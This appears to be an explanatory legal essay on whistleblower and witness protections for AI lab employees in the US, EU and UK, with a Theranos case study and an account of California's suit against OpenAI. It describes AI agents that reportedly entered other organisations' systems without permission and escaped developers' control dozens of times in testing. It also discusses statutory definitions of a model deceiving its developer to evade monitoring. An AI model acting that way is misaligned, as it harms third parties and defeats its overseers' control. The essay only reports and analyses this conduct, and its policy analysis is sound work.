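> Staff assigned to an outside evaluation may discuss anything relevant to it with the people named below, except customer data, legally privileged material and unpublished model designs. They must use the shared workspace, which keeps every message. Anyone unsure about a document can send it to the named reviewer, who will answer within two working days. The company will not discipline anyone for sharing what the reviewer approved.

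Under this rule, Korbak's Signal messages would have been a clear breach, and he would have known that before he sent them. OpenAI could have asked him to move the conversation to Slack in July. His messages on Slack would have been safe unless they described a model's design. Balesni's proposal was not part of METR's inquiry, so he would have needed the reviewer's approval, and the approved copy would now show what he was allowed to send. The rule would not have affected Wang, whose dispute is about an inbox.

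Mint quotes Korbak asking for clear rules on how staff can deal with auditors, and reports that he has heard from colleagues who are now afraid to talk to third parties. His evidence is second-hand, and OpenAI says that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety groups. These statements could both be true, since a researcher with a clear assignment has less to fear than one who has to guess what is allowed. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues more harshly that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for allegedly doing so. That fairly describes how it looks to staff, but it assumes that the three shared information OpenAI had promised to share, which is disputed.

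A written rule would work badly if the reviewer were the person under suspicion. Our engineer would be unlikely to ask the head of safety to approve a message saying that the head of safety had skipped a test. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow evaluators to interview staff in private. A lab could agree to that and keep its right to redact trade secrets from the published report. The engineer could then speak freely without the lab's designs being published.

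## Which reports to authorities the law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report violations, but many of the AI dangers that worry insiders involve no violation. In the United States, Congress has protected private-sector whistleblowers through separate laws for particular industries or types of wrongdoing, such as aviation safety, nuclear power and corporate fraud, but it has passed none for AI. An employee who reports a dangerous but lawful practice to the authorities needs a statute that protects warnings about danger, and whether one exists depends largely on where the employee works.

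Suppose a training engineer at our invented lab discovers that its newest agents run all night on company computers without any human or automated monitoring. He worries that one could escape and attack other companies. He doesn't work on safety. The lab has never told investors or the public that it monitors these agents, and no American law requires it to monitor them. His manager says monitoring will have to wait, so the engineer writes to a government office, and the lab fires him. Whether a law helps him depends on whom it covers, what it requires him to believe, who may receive his report and what he can win.

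### Securities law and the effect of a stock-market listing

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting fraud, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report what they reasonably believe is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or another fraud on shareholders. It covers reports made inside the company, to a federal agency or to Congress, but not to the press, so it did not protect the two Boeing auditors. If a company dismisses employees for a protected report, they have 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. They can win their job back, lost pay with interest, and legal costs.

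The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, has stronger remedies. An employee can go straight to federal court, usually within six years, and win twice the lost pay. If a case brings penalties above $1 million, the SEC also pays the whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. Dodd-Frank applies to private companies too, because they can also deceive investors. In 2018, for example, the SEC charged Theranos, a blood-testing company that never went public, with fraud.

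But Dodd-Frank protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the data-centre company Digital Realty, told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company dismissed him soon afterwards. He missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, so he sued under Dodd-Frank. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC, and he had not done so.

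The decision disadvantages most AI insiders, since they usually complain to a manager first. However, the Court added that someone who reports both to the SEC and internally is protected even if the employer punishes them only for the internal report. SEC rules now require the employee to report to the agency in writing before the retaliation occurs. A lab employee who suspects that the company is deceiving investors is therefore safer writing to the SEC at the same time as the manager, or at least before a difficult meeting.

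Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 brought its staff under Sarbanes-Oxley, which already covered Google and Meta. OpenAI does not appear to have listed, so its employees must generally rely on Dodd-Frank for federal protection. (Sarbanes-Oxley can also cover staff of a listed company's contractors, but several courts have limited this to fraud connected with the listed company.)

California law already protected internal reports of securities fraud, so the listing changes less for an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco than one might expect. It adds a federal claim that the company can't force into private arbitration. It also requires Anthropic to publish regular reports to shareholders, which gives its staff more official statements to compare with what they see at work, though the training engineer has no such statement to cite.

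The False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the federal government, has a similar limit. A lab that lied about monitoring to win a Pentagon contract might owe money under the act, but a lab that said nothing would not. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that the act lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and share the proceeds.

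### California's general law and SB 53

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting a breach of a federal, state or local law or regulation. They may tell a government agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages.

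The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies two gaps in the section that matter for AI. It doesn't cover contractors, although labs often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour, and it doesn't protect reports of danger that involve no violation. The state's fine for retaliation is also small, at up to $10,000 per violation. The Institute points out that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for breaches of its other requirements.

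SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses dangers that were previously legal, partly by making some of them illegal. It applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and may not make materially false statements about those risks. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

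Since these duties are now law, section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of them. In 2024, a lab that skipped a test it had promised to run would only have broken a promise. Now, if our engineer worked at a large lab that had promised in its framework to run the test her colleagues skipped, she could report the empty folder to the attorney general as a suspected violation.

SB 53 also protects some warnings about dangers that break no law, but only if a "covered employee" makes them. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include the theft of a model's weights that causes harm, a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

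The danger must also be large. A catastrophic risk is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will play a significant part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion of property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
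- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

These limits leave out some serious dangers. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a model whose errors killed hundreds of people separately might not qualify, because there would be no single incident. A cyberattack that a person directed would not qualify either, however large it was. A risk of 49 deaths would apparently be too small. It's also hard for an engineer to judge whether an escaped agent would do $1 billion of damage or only $100 million, and the Institute fears that this uncertainty will discourage people from reporting. Employees don't have to prove the figure, though, since reasonable cause to believe it is enough.

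The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, lets a covered employee report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate. The Institute doubts whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The remedies are better than the small fine suggests. A court can award legal fees. It can also order the company to undo a dismissal while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend that order. The judge must also consider whether leaving the dismissal in place would frighten other employees.

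### The anonymous channel and the late amendments

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give covered employees a reasonable way to report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law anonymously inside the company. Each month, the developer must tell the person who made the report how the investigation is going and what the company has done in response. It must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for reports that accuse them. This addresses a failure before the Challenger launch, when the objection never reached the people who made the final decision.

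The Institute for Law & AI describes two weaknesses in the channel. First, a person needs only a good-faith belief to use it, but the ban on retaliation applies only if they had reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore follow the procedure correctly and still have no claim if the company identified and dismissed them. Second, SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify the person who made a report. If only thirty people may use the channel, the details of a report will often reveal who wrote it.

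Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An earlier version of the bill on LegiPlex supports the point about eligibility, because it offered the anonymous channel to "an employee" and not just to a covered employee. But another change broadened the bill by lowering the threshold for covered risks from more than 100 people to more than 50.

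Section 1102.5 protects all employees who report violations, so "illusion" is too strong a word for that protection. The word is fair for what SB 53 offers the training engineer and anyone else outside safety work who wants to report a danger that breaks no law. It's uncertain how many people SB 53 excludes. The Institute thinks the law probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, and that a broad reading could include everyone in information security, since they protect the model's weights. A narrow reading could include only the people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. Even the broad reading would leave out many of the people who train models, design products or sell them.

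An employee may be able to find out whether the lab thinks SB 53 covers him. The law requires labs to tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by sending each of them a written notice every year and getting an acknowledgement. A lab that sends individual notices has to decide who gets one. Its decision wouldn't bind a court, but an engineer who had acknowledged a notice would be in a much stronger position if the lab later argued that the law didn't cover him.

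### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets safety and reporting duties for frontier developers but appears to have no whistleblower clause of its own. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* is therefore misleading about New York when it describes whistleblower protections as a common feature of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

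New York needs such a clause less than California did, because since 2022 section 740 of its Labor Law has protected current and former employees, and many independent contractors, who report something they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They can report it to a supervisor or a public body, which includes law enforcement, regulators and legislators. They must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, but not if, for instance, the danger is imminent and serious or they reasonably believe the supervisor already knows and won't correct the problem. A court can order reinstatement, back pay, legal fees and, if the employer acted maliciously, punitive damages.

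Most states protect only reports of violations, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The paper names New York as the exception, but Illinois has had a similar rule since January 2025, when it amended its general Whistleblower Act. An Illinois employee needs only a good-faith belief that the employer's practice breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The employee can report to a government agency or to a supervisor, officer or director, and can win reinstatement, back pay and damages if the employer retaliates.

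SB 315, the Illinois frontier AI law, is best known for requiring independent audits. Any whistleblower clause in it would matter less than California's does, because the state's general whistleblower act already covers reports of dangers that break no law. SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act will also give staff more violations to report. A training engineer in New York or Chicago is therefore in a much better position than one in San Francisco.

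### European and British law

The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers far more people than the American laws do. Employees, contractors, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees and job applicants can qualify, as can a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives if they might suffer retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the lack of protection for relatives under American law matters in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

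Someone who reports must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that it concerns a breach the directive covers. They can report inside the company or directly to an authority. Public disclosure is protected only under the narrower conditions that apply to leaks. National laws must provide full compensation and some way to stop retaliation while a case is under way, but the details differ by country.

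The European Commission's AI Office, the authority for the most capable models, launched an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously in any official EU language, attach documents and answer the Office's follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Someone who used the tool to report a breach of the AI Act could not rely on the directive during the first eight months if their employer found out. The directive now protects them because it covers reports to EU bodies on the same terms as reports to national authorities. It also protects anonymous reporters whom the employer later identifies.

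The directive still requires a breach, but the AI Act makes breaches easier to find. Under Article 55, companies with the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks" from developing, selling or using them. Running powerful agents overnight with no monitoring might violate that duty, even if the company never promised to monitor anything. The directive also covers reasonable suspicions and conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, which would help an engineer who can't tell exactly what Article 55 requires. But the duty is broad, so a lab could reply that it mitigated the risk in another way, such as by isolating the agents from the internet.

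Protection also depends on where the employee works. An engineer in San Francisco can report to the EU's AI Office, but if the lab fires him, a California court will normally apply American law.

The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute, but its Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects employees and most people who work personally for a company, including agency staff. To be protected, they must reasonably believe that they are acting in the public interest and that their information tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include cases where somebody's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered", even if nobody has broken a law.

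The word "likely" may exclude some AI warnings from protection. In *Kraus v Penson* (2003), the Employment Appeal Tribunal decided that a "likely" breach of a legal obligation meant one that was more probable than not. If tribunals apply the same test to danger, a researcher who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% might not qualify for protection. The researcher could try to describe a more probable danger, such as injuries from a cyberattack on hospitals, or argue that a 10% risk already endangers people.

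British workers have the most protection when they tell their employer. If they go to a regulator on the government's list of prescribed persons, they must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and within that regulator's remit. The list appears to include no AI safety regulator. The Health and Safety Executive is probably the closest, since it deals with dangers to the public from work activities, but it has little experience with AI models. Workers can also tell a member of Parliament about any matter within the remit of a regulator on the list.

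In the UK, a tribunal can award unlimited compensation to someone whose employer dismissed them for a protected disclosure. If they apply within seven days of the dismissal, it can also order the employer to keep paying them until the hearing. This law is important for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Its staff there can't count on protection under Sarbanes-Oxley, even though the parent company is listed in the US, because American courts have generally refused to apply that law to people who work abroad.

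### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a federal bill for AI workers in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The bill, US Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report two kinds of problem. The first, an AI security vulnerability, is a lapse that could let somebody steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. The second, an AI violation, is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

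The bill would have protected the OpenAI staff who complained about weak security if the company had dismissed them for it. It would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, supervisors and colleagues with authority to act. The person making the report would need only a reasonable belief.

Sayidali and colleagues consider the standard for danger the bill's defining strength. It comes from the law for federal employees, which the air marshal Robert MacLean relied on, and they say courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. They're right, but courts do consider how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. A report about the agents that run unmonitored tonight would probably qualify. A fear about a model that nobody has built yet might be too remote.

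The wording is also slightly narrower than supporters suggest, because it refers to a failure to respond to a danger, not just to a danger. If an engineer reported a danger that nobody at the lab knew about yet, the lab might argue that it hadn't failed to respond to anything. The training engineer wouldn't face this problem because his manager had already put the matter off. Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself, as New York does.

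An employee would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court for a jury trial if the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days. The remedies would be reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensation and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or require arbitration first.

Under the bill, people must complain to the Labor Department before they can go to court. For those complaints, the bill uses the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law, which allows 90 days. The Legal 500 describes the bill as giving people six years to file a claim, but that limit applies to the court case. Unless Congress adds a longer deadline for complaints, somebody who waited a year to find a lawyer might be too late.

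Twenty-two whistleblower and AI policy groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, backed the bill in a letter to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement published by the Office of Sen. Chris Coons (2025) that the bill would keep fear of retaliation from silencing staff. A companion bill, H.R. 3460, is before the House.

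Its best-informed critics want it to go further. AIWI proposes that the law forbid employers from impeding any report, as the SEC's rule on confidentiality agreements does, so that it would apply even before an employee suffers retaliation. AIWI also wants courts to be able to order temporary relief once there is reasonable cause to believe that retaliation happened. Such relief, which SB 53 already allows, would matter a great deal to someone whose visa or unvested equity depends on keeping the job.

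AIWI also proposes protecting public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This would bring American law closer to the EU directive. It's probably the hardest of the three proposals to pass, because a mistaken public disclosure can permanently expose a trade secret, which a mistaken report to a regulator usually can't do.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. The bill did not pass, and The Legal 500 described it as still pending on 5 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026)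 says negotiations over other additions to the defence bill continued that month.

If neither bill becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a member of the next Congress will have to reintroduce the protections. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Grassley will no longer chair the Judiciary Committee. A new attempt is likely because the bill's co-sponsors include several Democrats.

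### Whether the FRONTIER Act would displace state protections

A separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would regulate frontier developers nationally and override some state laws. It would probably leave state whistleblower protections in place, though it could change what they're useful for.

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a long draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft included whistleblower protections and could have overridden the frontier laws in all three states. Federal protections would have replaced some of the state protections for staff. Trahan's office argued, in a document quoted by ArcaMax, that standards for transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection belong at the federal level.

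*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the authors later split the draft into 11 bills. They introduced the part on catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes nine sections, none of which deals with whistleblowers. The section on state law would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. It would preserve laws that apply generally.

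California's section 1102.5, New York's section 740 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act apply to employers in general, so they should survive. SB 53's protection for covered employees is less certain to survive. Whistleblowing isn't one of the three areas, but the summary names SB 53 as a target, and a lab could argue that the anonymous channel is incident reporting. A court would probably reject this argument if a lab applied it to the ban on retaliation, because the ban regulates how the company treats its staff.

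The larger effect would be indirect. If Congress overrode SB 53's duties to publish and follow a safety framework, Californians could no longer report breaches of them. But the FRONTIER Act would create similar federal duties, and section 1102.5 also protects reports of federal violations. Employees could therefore mostly report violations of federal law instead, except for any danger that only the state law had addressed.

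Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan has been rewriting the bill to override only less strict state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan's version would be even less likely to override SB 53's protections, since the FRONTIER Act has none of its own to compare them with.

### The unmonitored agents under nine laws

The table assumes that the training engineer is an employee, works where each law applies, and reports to an office the law allows. The last row also assumes that Congress passes Grassley's bill as written.

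| Law | Does it protect him? | Main reason | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No | He is not reporting fraud | A listed lab told shareholders that it monitored the agents |
| Dodd-Frank | No | He is not reporting a securities violation | The lab misled investors, and he wrote to the SEC before his dismissal |
| California, section 1102.5 | No | No American law required monitoring | The lab's SB 53 framework promised it |
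| California, SB 53 | Probably not | He has no responsibility for safety incidents | His job included monitoring, and he reasonably feared harm above the threshold |
| New York, section 740 | Probably | The danger seems substantial and specific, and he told his manager first | The danger was remote or speculative |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Probably | He believes in good faith that there is a substantial and specific danger | The danger was too vague |
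| EU directive | Possibly | The lack of monitoring may breach Article 55 of the AI Act | The lab had reduced the risk in another way |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Possibly | The law covers dangers to health or safety, even lawful ones | A tribunal decided that the harm was not "likely" |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Probably | The lab failed to respond to a danger he had raised | The lab had responded reasonably |

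If the lab promised monitoring in the right document, even in one sentence, that could reverse any of the first three answers. This gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to promise as little as possible. SB 53 partly prevents that by requiring a large developer's framework to explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. But the lab can still describe its approach so vaguely that almost nothing would count as a breach.

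Even a protected report may not lead to action. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a catastrophic danger breaks no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Even if a monitoring engineer reported the same agents and kept his job, the agents might still run unwatched the next night. The AI Office could do more, because it can demand information, order a company to reduce a serious risk and fine it for breaking the AI Act.

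## Cooperating with investigators, courts and legislators

An insider who reports a problem decides what to say and to whom, but once an investigation or lawsuit begins, somebody else may choose the questions. If our engineer phones the attorney general's office about the empty results folder, she is volunteering information, and any protection she has comes from whistleblower laws. If the office later sends her a subpoena, she must comply or persuade a judge to cancel or narrow it.

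An employee who ignores a subpoena can be fined or jailed. But a subpoena also protects her against a claim that she broke her confidentiality agreement, because courts generally put their need for evidence ahead of such agreements, as they did with Jeffrey Wigand. Many agreements have an exception for subpoenas and require only that the employee tell the company first, so it can object or ask the court to seal its trade secrets. The exception covers only what the subpoena asks for, so if it asks for test results and she adds a description of the model's design, she may still have broken her contract. Some willing witnesses ask for a "friendly subpoena" so that nobody can say they volunteered.

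### When the company's lawyers ask the questions

After a serious incident, the company often investigates too. It can't jail an employee for refusing to answer, but it can usually dismiss her, and it doesn't always need the legal authority that the state would. In September 2026, OpenAI's security staff asked three researchers to unlock their phones. Police would normally have needed a warrant, but the security staff needed only the consent of the researchers, whose jobs were at risk.

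If a company lawyer conducts the interview, it should begin with an Upjohn warning. The lawyer tells the employee that he represents the company, not her, and that the attorney-client privilege belongs to the company, so it can give her answers to prosecutors without her consent. The warning is needed because the privilege can cover employees' answers, as the Supreme Court ruled in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In that case, the drug company Upjohn had asked its managers about suspicious payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities wanted their answers.

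The Court also held that the privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a prosecutor could still ask our engineer whether the folder was empty. The company can't make an existing test report privileged by sending the lawyer a copy, either.

Lying in such an interview can be a crime. In 2004, former executives of the software company Computer Associates pleaded guilty to obstructing justice after they lied to its outside lawyers, knowing that the lawyers would pass the lies on to the government. An employee who may have done something wrong therefore needs her own lawyer before the interview.

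A company can ask an employee to keep an interview in an internal investigation confidential, but it can't use that request to keep her from going to the authorities. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that threatened discipline if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC didn't know of anyone the statement had stopped from coming forward.

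### When pressure on a witness is a crime

Section 1512 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes witness tampering a federal crime. It forbids using threats, intimidation or corrupt persuasion to stop someone from testifying in a federal court, before Congress or in a federal agency proceeding, or from telling a federal officer about a possible federal crime. These offences normally carry a maximum sentence of 20 years.

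The word "corrupt" matters because lawyers legitimately advise witnesses every day. In 2005, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had urged staff to follow its policy of destroying old documents as an investigation of its client Enron approached, because the trial judge had not required the jury to find that the firm knew it was doing wrong. A manager who tells our engineer that she may bring a lawyer to an FBI interview is not tampering, but he probably is if he tells her that she'll lose her visa unless she forgets about the folder.

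Section 1513(e) makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to deliberately retaliate against a person for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence. Retaliation expressly includes interfering with a person's job or livelihood. The section applies to every employer, so staff at OpenAI have the same protection as staff at a listed company.

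However, the officer has to be federal. A lab that dismissed our engineer for telling the FBI that it had lied to investors about its tests could be committing this crime. If she had told only California's attorney general, she would have to rely on state law, which has its own offence of dissuading a witness. Prosecutors have rarely used section 1513(e), and courts have generally not let employees sue under it. It is therefore more useful as a warning in a letter from her lawyer than as a way to get her job back.

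### Two witnesses at Theranos

Theranos claimed that it could run many blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. Tyler Shultz, a young employee whose grandfather George Shultz sat on the board, worried about how the company handled proficiency testing. Laboratories show that their results are accurate by analysing samples sent from outside, which they must treat like patients' samples. Theranos analysed the outside samples on conventional machines but used its own device for some patients' tests.

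In March 2014, Shultz used a false name to describe the practice to New York's health department. An official replied that it would break state and federal rules, and Shultz filed an anonymous complaint. In April he emailed the chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, about the accuracy of the tests. Her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, sent a scathing reply, and Shultz resigned. Erika Cheung, a laboratory associate who had seen the company's device repeatedly fail quality checks, left the same month.

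Both later spoke to John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal*. In 2015, two Theranos lawyers confronted Shultz at his grandfather's house, and the company then pressed him to sign a statement about his contact with the reporter. He refused, and his family spent more than $400,000 on legal fees. A man waited outside Cheung's new workplace to hand her a letter from Theranos's lawyers threatening a lawsuit. In September 2015, she wrote to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that regulates clinical laboratories, and inspectors arrived unannounced that month.

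| | Tyler Shultz | Erika Cheung |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | His emails to the state regulator and Holmes, and Balwani's reply | A letter to the federal regulator about failed quality checks and unreliable results |
| What followed | Confirmation that the practice would break the rules | A surprise inspection |
| Part in the criminal trials | Prosecutors did not call him at Holmes's trial | She testified against both Holmes and Balwani |

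The inspectors found problems at the company's California laboratory that put patients in immediate danger, and the agency revoked the laboratory's licence in 2016. Cheung's letter worked because the agency could enter the laboratory, examine its records and compare them with existing standards, so nobody had to take a former junior employee's word for it. No American agency has similar routine powers to inspect an AI lab's tests.

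Cheung's evidence was less decisive in court. Holmes's lawyers pointed out that Cheung had been a recent graduate and that more qualified people had run the laboratory. In January 2022, the jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients, the charges closest to what Cheung had seen. A different jury convicted Balwani of defrauding both groups. In both cases, prosecutors also needed evidence from investors and more senior scientists about what Theranos had promised and what its managers knew.

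### Former employees and the lawsuits against OpenAI

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, asked the court in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company to accept an amicus brief, in which people outside a case give a judge arguments or information. According to Fortune, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request for them. The former employees said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly told staff that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission, and had used it in recruiting. They argued that giving up that control would violate the mission.

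The twelve people who filed the amicus brief volunteered, so Musk's lawyers didn't have to subpoena them and OpenAI's lawyers couldn't cross-examine them on it. The brief was therefore much weaker evidence than the sworn testimony that Sutskever, Murati and Toner later gave about Altman's dismissal. But it was useful evidence of what OpenAI's leaders had promised, because all twelve had heard similar statements.

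Former employees also joined an appeal to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who oversees charities in the state, Fortune reported. In May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Many other people had also objected, so it's hard to say how much the former employees contributed to that decision. A year later, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to reopen his agreement with OpenAI, citing new evidence from the Musk trial, according to EyesOnOpenAI's *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026).

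Insiders' statements can also become less accurate when other litigants reuse them. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in a private lawsuit, quotes an employee who said that OpenAI had planned a launch party before it knew the model was safe. It also quotes Sutskever and Murati on Altman's honesty, but claims that the board fired him "over safety concerns". WilmerHale found otherwise, and Toner said there was no single cause. A complaint contains one side's allegations, and quoting an insider in it doesn't prove that the insider was right.

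Suchir Balaji, who helped collect the data used to train GPT-4, left OpenAI in August 2024. That October he told the *New York Times* that he thought the company's use of copyrighted material broke the law. OpenAI says training on publicly available data is fair use, an exception in copyright law. The newspaper was suing OpenAI, and in November its lawyers named Balaji in a court filing as one of the people whose files probably held relevant documents. He died that month. San Francisco's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, and the police found no evidence of foul play.

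Balaji had told the Associated Press that he would try to testify in the strongest copyright cases. His view of fair use was a legal opinion on a question the courts would have had to decide, but he could have contributed more as a witness to how OpenAI gathered and used its data. After his death, the newspaper could still ask the court to make OpenAI search his work files.

### Testimony to legislators

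In September 2024, Saunders and Toner testified before a Senate subcommittee alongside former employees of Google and Meta. Saunders said that for long periods he and hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. His claim was much more specific than most public warnings, and a committee could have checked it by requesting OpenAI's access records. Two years later, the staff who spoke to Reuters about security at OpenAI described a similar problem.

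Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy executive at Facebook, testified to another Senate subcommittee in April 2025 despite a severance agreement that restricted criticism. A month earlier, an arbitrator had ordered her to stop promoting her memoir about the company. She told senators that Facebook, now Meta, had briefed Chinese officials on AI and other technologies. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality". Her case shows why a public hearing can matter to someone who has signed such an agreement, since she could still speak to senators while barred from promoting her book.

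Jacob Coxon, whose resignation had reached a very large audience, testified to the New York City Council on 5 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, had asked him to appear and had urged other AI whistleblowers to testify. The council was considering several AI bills, including one to reward whistleblowers. The companies had less choice about cooperating, since the council had warned labs that it might subpoena them and had already subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit.

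Coxon could tell the council what researchers feared and how they spoke about the race between labs. He was a weaker witness on misconduct, because he had already said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. His testimony was still useful, since legislators also need to know whether staff believe the risks their employers describe. But much of his warning was a prediction, whereas Saunders gave the senators a claim they could investigate.

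### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the breach of Hugging Face and similar incidents. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safeguards and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it endangers a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court-ordered changes, the surrender of profits from any misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation.

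OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab had identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

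Bonta and OpenAI also disagree about how well the company cooperated. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. But OpenAI also told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The state learned the larger number by asking the company, so no insider had to risk a job to reveal it. Losing control of an agent doesn't necessarily mean that it carried out a successful attack.

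The opening pages of the complaint rely mainly on OpenAI's own statements and on what happened to its victims. They also quote "current and former employees" on the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". These words match a public statement by Paul Christiano that Raj quotes in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and made the statement in September 2026, a day after joining the nonprofit's board. He was describing the whole industry, and said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. The quotation therefore supports Bonta's argument that the danger is serious, but not his claim that OpenAI ignored warnings about its testing.

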